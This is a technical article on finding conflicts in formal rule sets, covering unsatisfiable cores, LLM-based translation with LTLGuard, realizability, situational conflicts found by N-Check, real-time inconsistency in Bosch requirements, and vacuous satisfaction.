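If 100 rules turn out to be unsatisfiable, the developer needs to know which of them clash. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a group of rules that cannot all hold together, but can if any one of them is removed. In *Property Specification Patterns at Work*, Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues describe a simple deletion algorithm for finding one. It takes out one rule at a time and calls the solver on the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the algorithm discards the rule, because the remaining rules conflict without it. If the rest is satisfiable, the algorithm puts the rule back.

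Suppose that the three request rules share a handbook with a harmless rule 4, "every message must eventually be delivered", or G(message → F delivered). The algorithm makes four calls, one per rule:

| Rule taken out | Rules checked | Result | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | satisfiable | it goes back in |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | satisfiable | it goes back in |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | satisfiable | it goes back in |
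| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | unsatisfiable | it stays out |

The algorithm returns rules 1, 2 and 3. It doesn't need to test them again after discarding rule 4, because a group that was satisfiable with rule 4 is still satisfiable without it.

If a set contains several cores, the order in which the algorithm goes through the requirements decides which one it finds. One of Narizzano and colleagues' examples has seven requirements and four cores. Going through the requirements from first to last leaves a core of three, while going from last to first leaves a core of two. So a minimal core is not always the smallest one. In Roveri and colleagues' comparison of four methods for finding a core on finite traces, the fastest method returned the smallest core in only about half the cases.

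With 100 rules, the deletion algorithm needs 100 calls even if only two of the rules conflict. Narizzano and colleagues also propose a faster algorithm that cuts the set in half. If one half is unsatisfiable, the algorithm drops the other half and repeats. If both halves are satisfiable, the conflict involves rules from both, so the algorithm searches each half while keeping the relevant rules from the other in place. This can reduce the number of calls to roughly the logarithm of the number of rules when the core is small, but it saves no calls when nearly every rule belongs to the core.

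A core made of whole rules can still be long, since one rule in a manual may fill a paragraph. Schuppan's method also trims inside the rules. In one of his examples, a request must lead to grants at each of the next three steps, no two grants may directly follow each other, and a cancellation blocks grants until somebody gives the go-ahead. These rules cannot all hold in a scenario where somebody makes a request. The trimmed core drops the cancellation rule and the third grant, because the first two grants already break the rule against consecutive grants. Schuppan extracts this core from the solver's proof in a single run, without calling the solver again for every part of every formula. For translated rules, a reviewer could also use a trimmed core to see which phrase of the English to compare with the formula.

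### Why listing every conflict is harder

Removing one conflict may leave others, so a developer might want a complete list of cores before changing anything. Finding a single core takes only polynomial memory, like the satisfiability check, but Ielo and colleagues point out that one set can have exponentially many cores. Repetition alone can cause this. If each of the three request rules appears in four chapters of a handbook, there are 12 formulas and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cores. Each core contains one copy of each rule, so all 64 represent the same conflict.

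Ielo and colleagues' tool found a single core in under a second for most of their formulas. It then had five minutes per formula to list all the cores. It finished all 129 formulas in a family of lift specifications, finding 8,310 cores in total, none with more than five rules. In two families of randomly generated rule sets, it finished only 286 of 935 sets and had found about 2.9 million cores in the others when time ran out. That is too many for anyone to read, but the tool outputs cores as it finds them, so a developer can start work on the first few immediately.

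Cores can also be large, with up to 1,000 formulas in one artificial family. A policy could contain a conflict this large if many small demands on the same limited resource added up to more than is available.

### LTLGuard: small models and three rules

Andresel and colleagues built LTLGuard for organisations that don't want to send confidential requirements to an outside company. It runs on language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for local computers, and works in four stages:

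1. It searches a store of 137 sentences with known formulas for those most similar to the new sentence and adds them to the prompt. The stored examples use placeholders instead of words such as "request", so that the search matches sentences by their temporal structure.
2. While the model writes a formula, a program called SynCode blocks any token that the grammar of LTL doesn't allow at that point.
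3. A parser checks the result and returns error messages to the model if the formula is still malformed.
4. A solver called BLACK checks the formulas together. If they are unsatisfiable, LTLGuard shows the engineer the conflicting requirements and a core, and also feeds the core back to the model.

Andresel and colleagues measured accuracy on 70 sentences, counting a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. They tried seven combinations of the components:

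| Model | Correct, model alone | Correct, best combination | Correct, full system | Well-formed, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 68.5% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 98.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion | 31.4% | 67.1% | 57.1% | 92.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.1% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 92.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 4 billion | 24.2% | 64.2% | 35.7% | 92.8% |

The retrieved examples helped most. When Andresel and colleagues added them to a setup that already used SynCode, the share of correct formulas rose from 50.0% to 75.7% for Qwen and from 15.7% to 60.0% for Phi-3 Mini. The full system also includes the LTL grammar in the prompt, which lowered accuracy for every model. Without the grammar, it is the combination that worked best for three of the models. The figures for the best combination are slightly inflated, because Andresel and colleagues picked it using the same 70 sentences. However,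 some of the errors are debatable. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", they expected G F safe, which requires the system to keep returning to safety, and counted the more literal F safe as wrong.

Retrieval can also make a benchmark look easier than it is. On 36 difficult sentences from another research group, LTLGuard with Qwen scored 75%, but 15 of these sentences had the same structure as an example in the store. Without the overlapping examples, the score fell to 50%. Andresel and colleagues also found that changing the formula stored with an example changed how the model translated similar sentences. This could help with a large rule set, since one well-chosen example could make the translator treat a phrase the same way in every rule, but a bad example would lead to the same mistake in all of them.

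To test whether LTLGuard can detect a contradiction, Andresel and colleagues gave it the three request rules and varied the wording of rule 2. All six wordings mean the same thing, so the right answer is always "unsatisfiable", with all three rules in the core. With the combination that worked best for Qwen, the results were:

| Wording of rule 2 | What LTLGuard produced | Verdict on the set |
|---|---|---|
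| "requests will not be granted" | the correct formula | unsatisfiable |
| "requests are not granted" | the correct formula | unsatisfiable |
| "no request shall be granted" | G ¬request | unsatisfiable, for the wrong reason |
| "requests shall not be granted" | G ¬request | unsatisfiable, for the wrong reason |
| "requests are never granted" | correct formulas, joined by "or" | conflict hidden |
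| "requests will never be granted" | correct formulas, joined by "or" | conflict hidden |

In two cases, the model translated a ban on grants as a ban on requests. The solver still found a contradiction, but it was between "nobody ever makes a request" and "somebody makes a request", and did not involve rule 1. Andresel and colleagues take this as evidence that consistency checking also catches translation errors. It caught this one only because rule 3 also involved requests. Without rule 3, the mistranslated set is satisfiable and the ban on requests goes unnoticed. An engineer who trusted the core might delete rule 3 to resolve the conflict, leaving the wrong formula in the set.

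The wordings with "never" failed in a different way. LTLGuard translated every rule correctly but joined the formulas with "or", so a trace no longer had to obey all of them. The trace in which nothing happens satisfies the result, so the solver reports no conflict. The full system joined them correctly. A simpler fix is to have the language model return a separate formula for each rule and let ordinary software join them with "and". The model can still receive all the rules at once, which helps it use the same propositions throughout.

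Every rule set in this test has three rules and contains the same contradiction. The test shows that a small change in wording can determine whether the solver detects a conflict. It can't measure how often LTLGuard would report false conflicts in a consistent handbook, or how well LTLGuard would handle a hundred rules.

### Almost two thousand rules from templates

Narizzano and colleagues tested much larger sets, but without a language model. Their requirements follow property specification patterns, a catalogue of sentence templates with known LTL formulas. An engineer who picks the template "it is always the case that if P holds, then S eventually holds" gets G(P → F S), the same form as the request rule. Other templates limit a requirement to part of a run, such as the time after some event. The engineer can still choose the wrong template, but translating the template into a formula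 is mechanical.

Their version of the templates can also compare numbers with fixed limits without an arithmetic solver. If the rules use 40 and 50 as temperature limits, the software creates one proposition each for "below 40", "exactly 40", "between 40 and 50" and "exactly 50". It adds axioms so that at most one of them is true at a time, and if none is true, the temperature is above 50. An ordinary LTL solver can then detect that a rule requiring a temperature below 40 contradicts one requiring a temperature above 50. The extra propositions and axioms make the formula at most quadratically longer.

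To see how far this scales, Narizzano and colleagues generated 2,560 random sets of 15 to 1,920 requirements and checked them with the SAT-based solver aalta. With 160 variables and up to eight limits, it handled sets of up to 1,920 requirements in under 500 seconds of processor time. With 640 variables and 32 limits, it solved just over 60% of the problems within ten minutes. In an earlier comparison on smaller sets, aalta was often far faster than its competitors, but going by the published counts it solved only 205 of 320 sets and failed on the rest before reaching the time limit.

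Larger random sets were also more likely to contain a conflict. At least 83 of the 320 sets with 60 requirements were inconsistent, compared with at least 210 of the 320 sets with 240. These proportions do not apply to handbooks, because people choose the rules carefully rather than at random. But each rule added to a handbook can also conflict with the rules already there.

Finding a core was much harder than detecting that a set was inconsistent. With ten minutes per set, the two algorithms found a core in this many cases:

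| Requirements per set | Inconsistent sets tested | Deletion algorithm | Halving algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 65 | 62 | 65 |
| 60 | 83 | 43 | 81 |
| 120 | 147 | 34 | 138 |
| 240 | 210 | 12 | 168 |

Neither algorithm found a core in any set of 480 requirements, although aalta could check sets four times as large for consistency. The median core contained two requirements, so even these results come from fairly simple conflicts. Cores that involve many rules would take the halving algorithm longer.

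Narizzano and colleagues also checked a real specification of 75 requirements for the controller of a robot arm that picks up objects and drops them in a bucket. The symbolic model checker NuSMV took 37.1 seconds of processor time to find a trace that satisfies all of them. They then planted six faults, one at a time, and NuSMV detected each in 1.7 to 50.4 seconds. At 50 seconds per call, the deletion algorithm would need about an hour to find a core among 75 requirements, which is slow but practical for a document that changes every few weeks.

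One of the planted faults resembles the request example. An existing requirement limits a joint to 10 degrees per second when an object is closer than 20 centimetres. The fault adds a requirement that the joint must turn faster than 15.5 degrees per second whenever the arm moves. Both can hold if the arm never moves near an object, and NuSMV found such a trace. The set became unsatisfiable only because the fault also required the arm to move at some point with an object 10 centimetres away. Without that requirement, the specification would have passed the check even though it prevents the arm from moving whenever an object is closer than 20 centimetres.

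The robot test is much closer in size to a handbook than LTLGuard's three rules, and it suggests that solvers can handle rule sets of this size. But people had formalised its requirements, and each faulty specification contained only one planted fault. A translator with LTLGuard's best accuracy of 78.6% would get about 16 of the same 75 requirements wrong, which would make the solver's result less reliable.

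## Conflicts that arise only in some situations

A developer can remove every contradiction that a satisfiability check finds and still have rules that fail in use. Suppose that an office has these two rules:

- Grant every request at once: G(request → granted).
- Grant nothing while the alarm is ringing: G(alarm → ¬granted).

The two rules are satisfiable together, because a trace can obey both if requests and alarms never coincide. But the agent that grants requests doesn't control when alarms or requests occur. If a request arrives while the alarm is ringing, granting it breaks the alarm rule and refusing it breaks the request rule. The rule set is therefore not realizable, because no agent can be sure of obeying it whatever its environment does.

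### Can any trace, any system or this agent obey the rules?

| Question | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can any trace obey the rules? | search an automaton for a trace that it accepts | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a system obey them whatever its environment does? | solve a game between the system and its environment | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Can this agent obey them in this environment? | combine the automaton with a model of the environment and compute the best policy | polynomial in the size of the combined model, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the rules |

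A satisfiability check lets the solver fill in the whole trace, including the requests and alarms. A realizability check divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. Each step is then a move in a game. In the office, the environment sets "request" and "alarm", and the agent answers by setting "granted":

| Request | Alarm | Answers that break no rule |
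|---|---|---|
| no | no | grant or refuse |
| yes | no | grant |
| no | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | none |

For rules like these, which a single bad step can break, the algorithm turns the rule set into a deterministic automaton and works backwards from the states in which a rule is broken. Those states are lost, and so is any state in which the environment has a move to which every response leads to a lost state. The last row of the table makes the start state lost, so the rules are unrealizable. "2EXPTIME-complete" means the running time can grow roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for rules of length n, far worse than for satisfiability.

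The order of moves also matters. If the agent had to decide whether to grant before seeing the inputs for that step, it would lose even if requests and alarms never coincided, because the environment could raise an alarm whenever the agent granted and send a request whenever it did not.

Developers can make the rules realizable by writing down what they assume about the environment, but the assumption has to go in the right place. The formula

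G ¬(request ∧ alarm) → (G(request → granted) ∧ G(alarm → ¬granted))

requires the agent to obey the rules only if requests and alarms never coincide, and an agent can do that. If the developer joins the assumption to the rules with "and" instead, the set stays unrealizable, because the agent now has to keep requests and alarms apart itself. For a satisfiability check, it is fine to join facts about the world to the rules with "and", as with the axioms that link propositions. In a realizability check, facts about inputs belong to the left of the arrow.

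Whether a particular agent can obey the rules depends on how often a request and an alarm coincide. If the office tests its alarm only at night, when nobody makes requests, the agent can obey both rules forever, although they are unrealizable. If a request and an alarm coincide on 1% of days, independently from day to day, even the best policy has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 days without a violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method for the vacuum-cleaning robot computes such probabilities, but it needs a model of the environment. Similarly, an agent that learns by trial and error cannot learn from its rewards how to handle a request and an alarm together if the two never coincide in training.

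### Vacuous and situational conflicts

Most work on SLEEC rules asks a question that lies between satisfiability and realizability: after which histories is it too late to obey all the rules? Consider three rules about events A, B and C:

1. When A happens, B must happen within 5 hours.
2. When B happens, C must happen within 5 hours.
3. When A happens, C must not happen within 10 hours.

If A happens at hour 0, B must follow by hour 5 and C by hour 10, but rule 3 forbids C until hour 10 has passed. Every occurrence of A therefore leads to a violation, and the rules are satisfiable only because A might never happen. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) call a rule vacuously conflicting if no trace that obeys the whole set triggers it. Rules 1 and 3 are vacuously conflicting because A triggers them, but rule 2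 is not, because B can happen without A and C can then follow in time.

Now suppose that rule 3 forbids C for only 7 hours. Whether the rules conflict then depends on when B happens:

| Time of B | Time allowed for C by rule 2 | What remains under rule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| hour 1 | hours 1 to 6 | nothing |
| hour 2 | hours 2 to 7 | nothing |
| hour 3 | hours 3 to 8 | after hour 7, up to hour 8 |
| hour 5 | hours 5 to 10 | after hour 7, up to hour 10 |

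With B at hour 1, nobody has broken a rule yet, but every continuation will break one. This is a situational conflict. A rule is situationally conflicting if some history triggers it without breaking any rule, but has no continuation that obeys the whole set. The definition also allows the developer to fix some future values of the measures, such as whether a user is underdressed. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case, in which every history that triggers the rule is of this kind.

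The same thing happens in LTL without clocks. For example, G(request → X granted) and G(alarm → X ¬granted) are the office rules delayed by one step. After a first step with both a request and an alarm, the automaton for each rule can still reach an accepting state, but the automaton for the two together cannot. A monitor that checks each rule separately would report a violation one step later than one that checks them together.

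A situational conflict doesn't prove that a rule set is unrealizable. With the 7-hour ban, a system that controls B can delay B until hour 5 and then carry out C between hours 7 and 8. This always avoids the conflict as long as A does not recur within eight hours. Conversely, a rule set can be unrealizable without any situational conflict. Suppose a care robot has the rule "when MealTime then UserEats within 30 minutes". No other rule conflicts with it and a satisfying continuation always exists, but the robot can't make the user eat. The search for situational conflicts misses this problem because it treats all later events as free choices, no matter who makes them.

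### How N-Check finds the conflicts

Feng and colleagues built a method called N-Check to find such problems in SLEEC rules. It translates the normalised form of each rule, without defeaters, into first-order logic, which can refer to individual events and their times. One rule for a robot that helps people get dressed is "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed". In simplified notation, its translation is:

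for every OpenCurtainRequest r: if underDressed is false at r.time, then there is an OpenCurtain c with r.time ≤ c.time ≤ r.time + 30

Another axiom ensures that each measure has only one value at any moment. Times are numbers, so the length of the formula does not depend on the length of the deadline. In LTL with steps of one second, a 30-minute deadline would need 1,800 nested X operators.

N-Check then turns each type of problem into a question for a satisfiability solver:

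| Problem | What the solver receives | Answer that reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| vacuous conflict of a rule | all the rules, and the statement that something triggers this one | unsatisfiable |
| rules too restrictive | all the rules, and a description of something the system must be able to do | unsatisfiable |
| rules insufficient | all the rules, and a description of something harmful | satisfiable |
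| redundant rule | all the other rules, and the statement that somebody breaks this one | unsatisfiable |
| situational conflict of a rule | a description of a history that triggers the rule while other duties block its response | satisfiable |

For example, one pair of rules requires the robot to call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot's designers want it to be able to stay with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes. The rules alone are satisfiable, but they force the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. Adding the desired behaviour makes the set unsatisfiable, which reveals the problem. Like Schuppan's scenarios, this check and the one for insufficient rules cover only behaviour that somebody has thought to describe.

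Situational conflicts are harder to encode because the solver would have to find a history for which all continuations fail, whereas a satisfiability query only checks whether something exists. N-Check avoids this by looking for a blocked response. Suppose the dressing robot must open the curtain within 40 minutes of calling for support, and must keep it closed for 30 minutes after certain requests. If such a request arrives 5 minutes after the call, the robot can still open the curtain between minutes 35 and 40. If it arrives 10 minutes after the call and the curtain is still closed, the curtain must stay closed for all the remaining time. The duty to open it is then blocked, provided that keeping it closed is "forced", meaning that the rules provide no alternative, such as an "otherwise" clause. The definitions of "blocked" and "forced" refer to each other, so the solver expands them only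 as far as needed.

Feng and colleagues prove that every situational conflict found in this way follows from the rules. But the method misses what they call transitive conflicts, in which the response becomes impossible only through a further duty. The rules about A, B and C can illustrate this if a fourth event, D, triggers the ban on C instead of A:

- When A happens, B must happen within 5 hours.
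- When B happens, C must happen within 5 hours.
- When D happens, C must not happen within 10 hours.

If A and D happen together, a violation is inevitable. No response is blocked at that moment, because nothing forbids B and nothing yet requires C. N-Check would still warn that B conflicts with the ban if B happens soon after D, but it would not report that a violation was already inevitable when A and D happened together.

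If a query is unsatisfiable, the solver returns a proof, and N-Check traces the proof back to the rules and highlights the triggers, conditions, responses and deadlines that it used. The result is similar to an unsatisfiable core, but it also leaves out the unused parts of each rule. For a harmful behaviour that the rules permit, N-Check shows a trace in which it happens. For a situational conflict, it shows a history and the clauses that conflict after it. In one example, a patient falls and the robot calls for support at the same moment. One rule requires the robot to keep a fallen patient company (with an exception that does not apply here), and another forbids this when the robot calls for support. These rules have the same form as the request and alarm rules.

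### Nine sets of SLEEC rules

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on nine systems, ranging from design studies to a deployed home assistant. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand before anybody ran the tool. These are the problems that N-Check found:

| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Blocked purposes | Harms permitted | False alarms | Seconds |
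|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, home assistance | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.0 |
| ASPEN, forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25.3 |
| AutoCar, giving way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 27.7 |
| BSN, health sensors | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 46.0 |
| DressAssist, dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.3 |
| CSI-Cobot, factory robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 25.3 |
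| DAISY, hospital triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30.4 |
| DPA, data-protection agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21.4 |
| SafeSCAD, driver attention | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 42.4 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 | |

The genuine problems in this table add up to 68, but the total is 62 in the paper's summary and 63 in its breakdown of how the teams resolved them. All six false alarms were about harms that the rules supposedly permitted. The teams traced them to descriptions that were too general, and some took long discussions to settle. For example, one team had to decide whether it was harmful to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

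N-Check found no vacuous conflicts, and neither did an older tool called AutoCheck. Feng and colleagues think the manual review had probably removed them. But the review had missed 20 situational conflicts, which affected six of the nine systems. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and arose in a situation that depended on two or three of the many measures. A reader comparing two such rules can easily overlook the one combination of circumstances in which they conflict.

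The people who wrote the rules and judged N-Check's output also co-authored the paper, although they worked separately from the people who built the tool. The study also gives no estimate of how many conflicts N-Check missed, which would include the transitive ones.

The sets are small, with about 26 rules on average and 39 in the largest. Based on the 20 conflicts found among 233 rules, a handbook of 100 rules would have about nine conflicts if conflicts grow in proportion to the number of rules, or about 32 if they grow in proportion to the number of pairs of rules. The nine systems don't show which estimate is closer, since the largest set had three conflicts and a set of 28 rules had eight.

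### When deadlines collide

Engineers at the car supplier Bosch and researchers at the University of Freiburg studied much the same problem in requirements for car components. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *rt-Inconsistency*, illustrate it with two requirements for infrared lamps that respond to a test signal:

- If the signal is on, the lamps must not stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- If the signal is on, the lamps must not come on in the next 6 seconds.

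Suppose the lamps are off and the signal lasts from second 4 to second 10. The lamps have to come on by second 14, because the first deadline starts when the signal does. But they have to stay off until second 16, because the ban starts again at every moment the signal is on. The requirements therefore conflict at second 14. A single signal of 4 seconds or less causes no conflict, so an engineer who imagines a short test pulse will see nothing wrong.

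A set of requirements is real-time inconsistent if some finite history obeys all of them but no infinite continuation does. This definition concerns the whole set, whereas the definition of a situational conflict refers to a rule that the history has just triggered. It also uses continuous time, so it covers collisions at any moment, not only at whole steps.

These defects are hard to find by testing. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* by Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019) describes what can happen if different parts of a program implement the two requirements. Both parts write to the same variable, and whether the lamp comes on depends on which part runs last. The program behaves correctly in most tests and fails only if a test happens to use the timing that triggers the conflict.

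To check for real-time inconsistency, Post and colleagues turn each requirement into an automaton with clocks. They then combine the automata into one that follows all the requirements at once, and a model checker called UPPAAL searches it for deadlocks, which are points where time cannot continue without a violation. They tried this on six sets of requirements from Bosch projects:

| Requirements | States | Transitions | UPPAAL's running time | Real-time consistent? |
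|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 900 | 69,183 | 37 seconds | no |
| 10 | 2,520 | 418,365 | 28 min 49 s | no |
| 10 | 895 | 36,541 | 1 h 16 min | no |
| 13 | 28 | 310 | under 1 second | yes |
| 16 | 27 | 729 | under 1 second | yes |
| 17 | 1,614 | 318,267 | out of memory | unknown |

Bosch had reviewed all six sets of requirements thoroughly, but three still contained real errors. An ordinary consistency check would not have found them, because every set was satisfiable. The running times depend little on the number of requirements, because a requirement with a deadline adds a clock and multiplies the number of states, while one such as "if the test signal is on, diagnosis is running" only rules states out.

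Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, extended the study to 16 sets of 9 to 81 requirements. People took two to three minutes to rewrite each requirement using English sentence templates, and software translated the results into logic. Seven sets were real-time inconsistent, and one contained a requirement that could never take effect. For two sets, with 48 and 58 requirements, every check ran out of memory. The longest successful run took 1 hour and 32 minutes, whereas engineers usually wait days for a manual review.

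The seven inconsistent sets had between 9 and 40 requirements, and the two sets with 81 requirements were both real-time consistent. Fixing the errors took up to ten rounds. Each time, Post and Hoenicke believed they had solved the problem, but the tool found another history that led to a collision.

### From 17 requirements to 701

The 2011 method builds one automaton for all the requirements, and each added requirement can multiply the number of states. Langenfeld and colleagues made three changes to avoid this.

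They now write a short program that runs all the small automata side by side, instead of building the combined automaton. In each round of its loop, the program picks an arbitrary length of time and moves all the clocks forward by that amount. It checks that every automaton may stay in its current state for that long, picks arbitrary new values for the variables, and checks that every automaton has a matching transition. The program's length grows with the sum of the automata's sizes, not their product. It contains error locations that it can reach only if the requirements conflict, and general-purpose verification software determines whether the program can ever reach them.

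A formula that describes every collision among all the requirements would still be exponentially long. Langenfeld and colleagues therefore check only two requirements with time limits at a time for collisions, together with all the requirements that have none. The program still runs the automata for the whole set, so it reports a pair only if the other requirements permit the history that leads to the collision. The check of each pair has its own timeout, so one difficult pair no longer prevents an answer for the others.

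They also simplify each check before running the verifier, and about 90% turn out to be trivially true at this stage. This matters because the largest set has 545 requirements with time limits, which form 148,240 pairs.

In one comparison, they merged their smaller examples into a set of 65 requirements. The old tool had no answer after two and a half hours, while the new one finished in 96 seconds. They then applied the new tool to ten sets from a Bosch project that was still under way:

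| Requirements | With time limits | Real-time inconsistencies | Checks that timed out | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 21 | 6 | 0 | 48 s |
| 50 | 47 | 13 | 0 | 5 min 40 s |
| 53 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 min 33 s |
| 58 | 53 | 13 | 0 | 6 min 21 s |
| 68 | 64 | 4 | 1 | 7 min 11 s |
| 100 | 95 | 109 | 0 | 3 min 29 s |
| 107 | 80 | 38 | 0 | 5 min 9 s |
| 263 | 234 | 73 | 18 | 3 h 58 min 36 s |
| 407 | 358 | 44 | 0 | 3 h 58 min 3 s |
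| 701 | 545 | 0 | 0 | 4 h 14 min 12 s |

The roughly 310 findings include nine requirements that could never take effect. Bosch classified 100 of the findings as major, although people had reviewed the requirements several times. It had not yet classified the rest, which concerned requirements that newer versions had already replaced. The number of findings did not increase with the size of the set. The set of 100 requirements had 109 inconsistencies, and the set of 701 had none.

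The tool found no conflicts in the largest set, but it checks only for conflicts between two requirements with time limits. Three deadlines could still conflict as a group, as the three request rules did. Langenfeld and colleagues expect most real inconsistencies to involve only a few requirements. The conflicts N-Check found fit that expectation, with two or three rules each, but this is weak evidence because N-Check also checks only for certain types of conflict.

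The tool also doesn't test realizability, because it does not distinguish inputs from outputs, so it can accept a repair that the system can't enforce. One of the repairs that Post and colleagues suggest for the infrared lamps adds requirements that the test signal last at most 3 seconds and then stay off for at least 10. These remove the real-time inconsistency. But if the signal comes from a mechanic's device, the lamp controller can't enforce either requirement. Both are then assumptions about the environment, and the conflict returns if somebody holds the button down for more than 3 seconds.

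People formalised all the rules in the N-Check and Bosch studies, and they made some mistakes. Langenfeld and colleagues report that nearly 70% of their findings, including typos and duplicates, led to a correction of the original requirements, while the rest led to a correction of the formal version. A language model that makes more translation errors than people do would presumably produce more findings that require correcting the formal version, and somebody would have to investigate each one to know which text to correct.

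Translation errors can also hide these conflicts, which often depend on exact time limits. If a translator turns "within 10 seconds" into F ("eventually"), the requirement on the infrared lamps can be met after the ban ends, so the analysis misses the conflict.

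## Rules that are satisfied without having any effect

A conditional rule is vacuously satisfied when it holds only because its condition never arises. For example, if nobody ever makes a request, the request rule G(request → F granted) holds even in an office that cannot grant anything. Vacuous satisfaction on a single trace means little, since any office can go some time without a request. It becomes a warning sign when no trace that the system can produce contains a request, because the system then passes the check regardless of how it would handle one.

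### Testing whether part of a rule matters

*Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) traces the idea to Beatty and Bryant, who in 1994 described formulas that hold trivially because their "if" part can never be true. Beer and colleagues published an automatic test in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much larger class of formulas in 1999.

The test begins once a model checker has established that a system satisfies a formula. Software then replaces one part of the formula so that the whole becomes as hard to satisfy as possible, and runs the model checker again. If the system still passes, the replaced part made no difference. The replacement is usually "false", but it is "true" for a part under an odd number of negations, and the "if" half of a rule counts as one negation. For the request rule, there are two replacements to try:

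| Part replaced | Replacement | New formula | What it means if the system still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F granted | false | G ¬request | nobody ever makes a request |
| request | true | G F granted | grants keep coming whether or not anybody asks |

If the system fails the first new formula, the model checker outputs a trace containing a request. The system satisfies the original rule, so this trace also contains the grant, and a developer can read it as an example of the rule taking effect.

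Model-checking researchers use "vacuous" more broadly (second row), for any formula with a part that makes no difference to the verdict. Beer and colleagues' test tries only one replacement per formula, while Kupferman and Vardi's tries replacing every part. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, applies more thorough testing to a model of a circuit that multiplies numbers. One rule for the model states that if a calculation starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid. The simpler test reports nothing, because calculations do start. But 20 of the 24 possible replacements left the verdict unchanged. Investigating them revealed that the model never set its start signal properly, that an overflow could corrupt part of the result, and that the output was always valid, whether or not the inputs were.

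### How many specifications pass vacuously

The best-known figure is a rule of thumb that Post and colleagues quote from Beer and colleagues. In the Beer group's experience, about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first check a new hardware design, and these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

Purandare and Somenzi counted vacuous passes among 588 formulas checked on 88 models, although they don't describe their examples as industrial. The formulas were in CTL, a relative of LTL that can also state that something happens on at least one possible path. The thorough test found vacuous passes in 100 formulas, which is 17% of the total and 21% of the 470 that passed. The simpler test could handle 411 of the formulas and flagged 34. In most cases, the thorough test took about as long as ordinary model checking.

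Some of these findings are false alarms. Purandare and Somenzi describe a correct rule that the test flagged only because the model stored the same information in a way that allowed a shorter formula. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which the people checking a system did not regard every vacuity as a problem, which contradicts Beer and colleagues' claim that vacuity always indicates one. A rule whose trigger never occurs is easier to judge than most other cases, because a developer usually knows whether the trigger, such as a request, is supposed to occur.

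### When the rules themselves disable a trigger

A developer who has just translated a handbook has no system to check yet. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues therefore define vacuity for formulas alone. A formula φ is inherently vacuous if it contains a part ψ that could be replaced by anything without changing which traces satisfy φ. They prove that φ is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies φ does so vacuously.

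If the third request rule from the consistency test, "some request will be made", is removed, only traces without requests satisfy the other two, G(request → F granted) and G ¬granted. On those traces, the first rule's requirement that requests be granted never applies. The two rules are together equivalent to G ¬request ∧ G ¬granted, so they forbid requests, although neither does so alone.

To test a part ψ, Fisman and colleagues replace it with a new proposition x that appears nowhere else, and ask a solver whether any trace satisfies

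φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]

where φ[ψ ← x] is the formula after the replacement. If no trace does, ψ has no effect. When ψ is what a rule demands after its trigger, this amounts to N-Check's query for vacuous conflicts: all the rules, plus the statement that the trigger occurs. For the request rule, that statement is F request, which is the third request rule. So a developer doesn't have to think of suitable scenarios. Software can produce one from the trigger of each conditional rule, and a handbook with 100 such rules needs 100 extra calls to the solver. Each call has the same worst-case complexity as an ordinary consistency check. If the question is what a system can guarantee whatever its environment does, the cost rises to that of realizability.

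Without these extra calls, a "consistent" verdict on a handbook can be worthless. If every rule has the form "when something happens, do something" or "never do something", the trace in which nothing ever happens satisfies them all. The set is therefore satisfiable no matter how many rules it contains or how badly they clash.

A larger set contains more rules, and more combinations of rules, that could make another rule's trigger impossible. Once a trigger is impossible, adding more rules cannot make it possible again.

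The effect of an impossible trigger depends on who controls it. Users make requests, and an agent can't stop them, so a rule set that excludes requests is unrealizable. If the trigger is one of the agent's own actions, the rules implicitly forbid that action. For example, an office may require recorded consent for every file the agent shares, and also forbid the agent from keeping records of consent. The agent can obey both rules by never sharing a file. The office may want this ban, but someone should decide whether to impose it.

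The test can also expose translation errors. In one of Fisman and colleagues' examples, a beginner wants to write "if an error is signalled, the signal stays on forever" and produces G(error → (error U error)) instead of G(error → G error). The beginner's formula is true on every trace, because "error U error" holds whenever there is an error. A solver would therefore never report a conflict between this rule and any other, but the vacuity test flags it. The test would also flag the office example in which a faulty translation of "nobody may grant what nobody has requested" made requests impossible. It would not flag a formula that uses "eventually" instead of "at the next step", because that formula still has an effect, though a weaker one.

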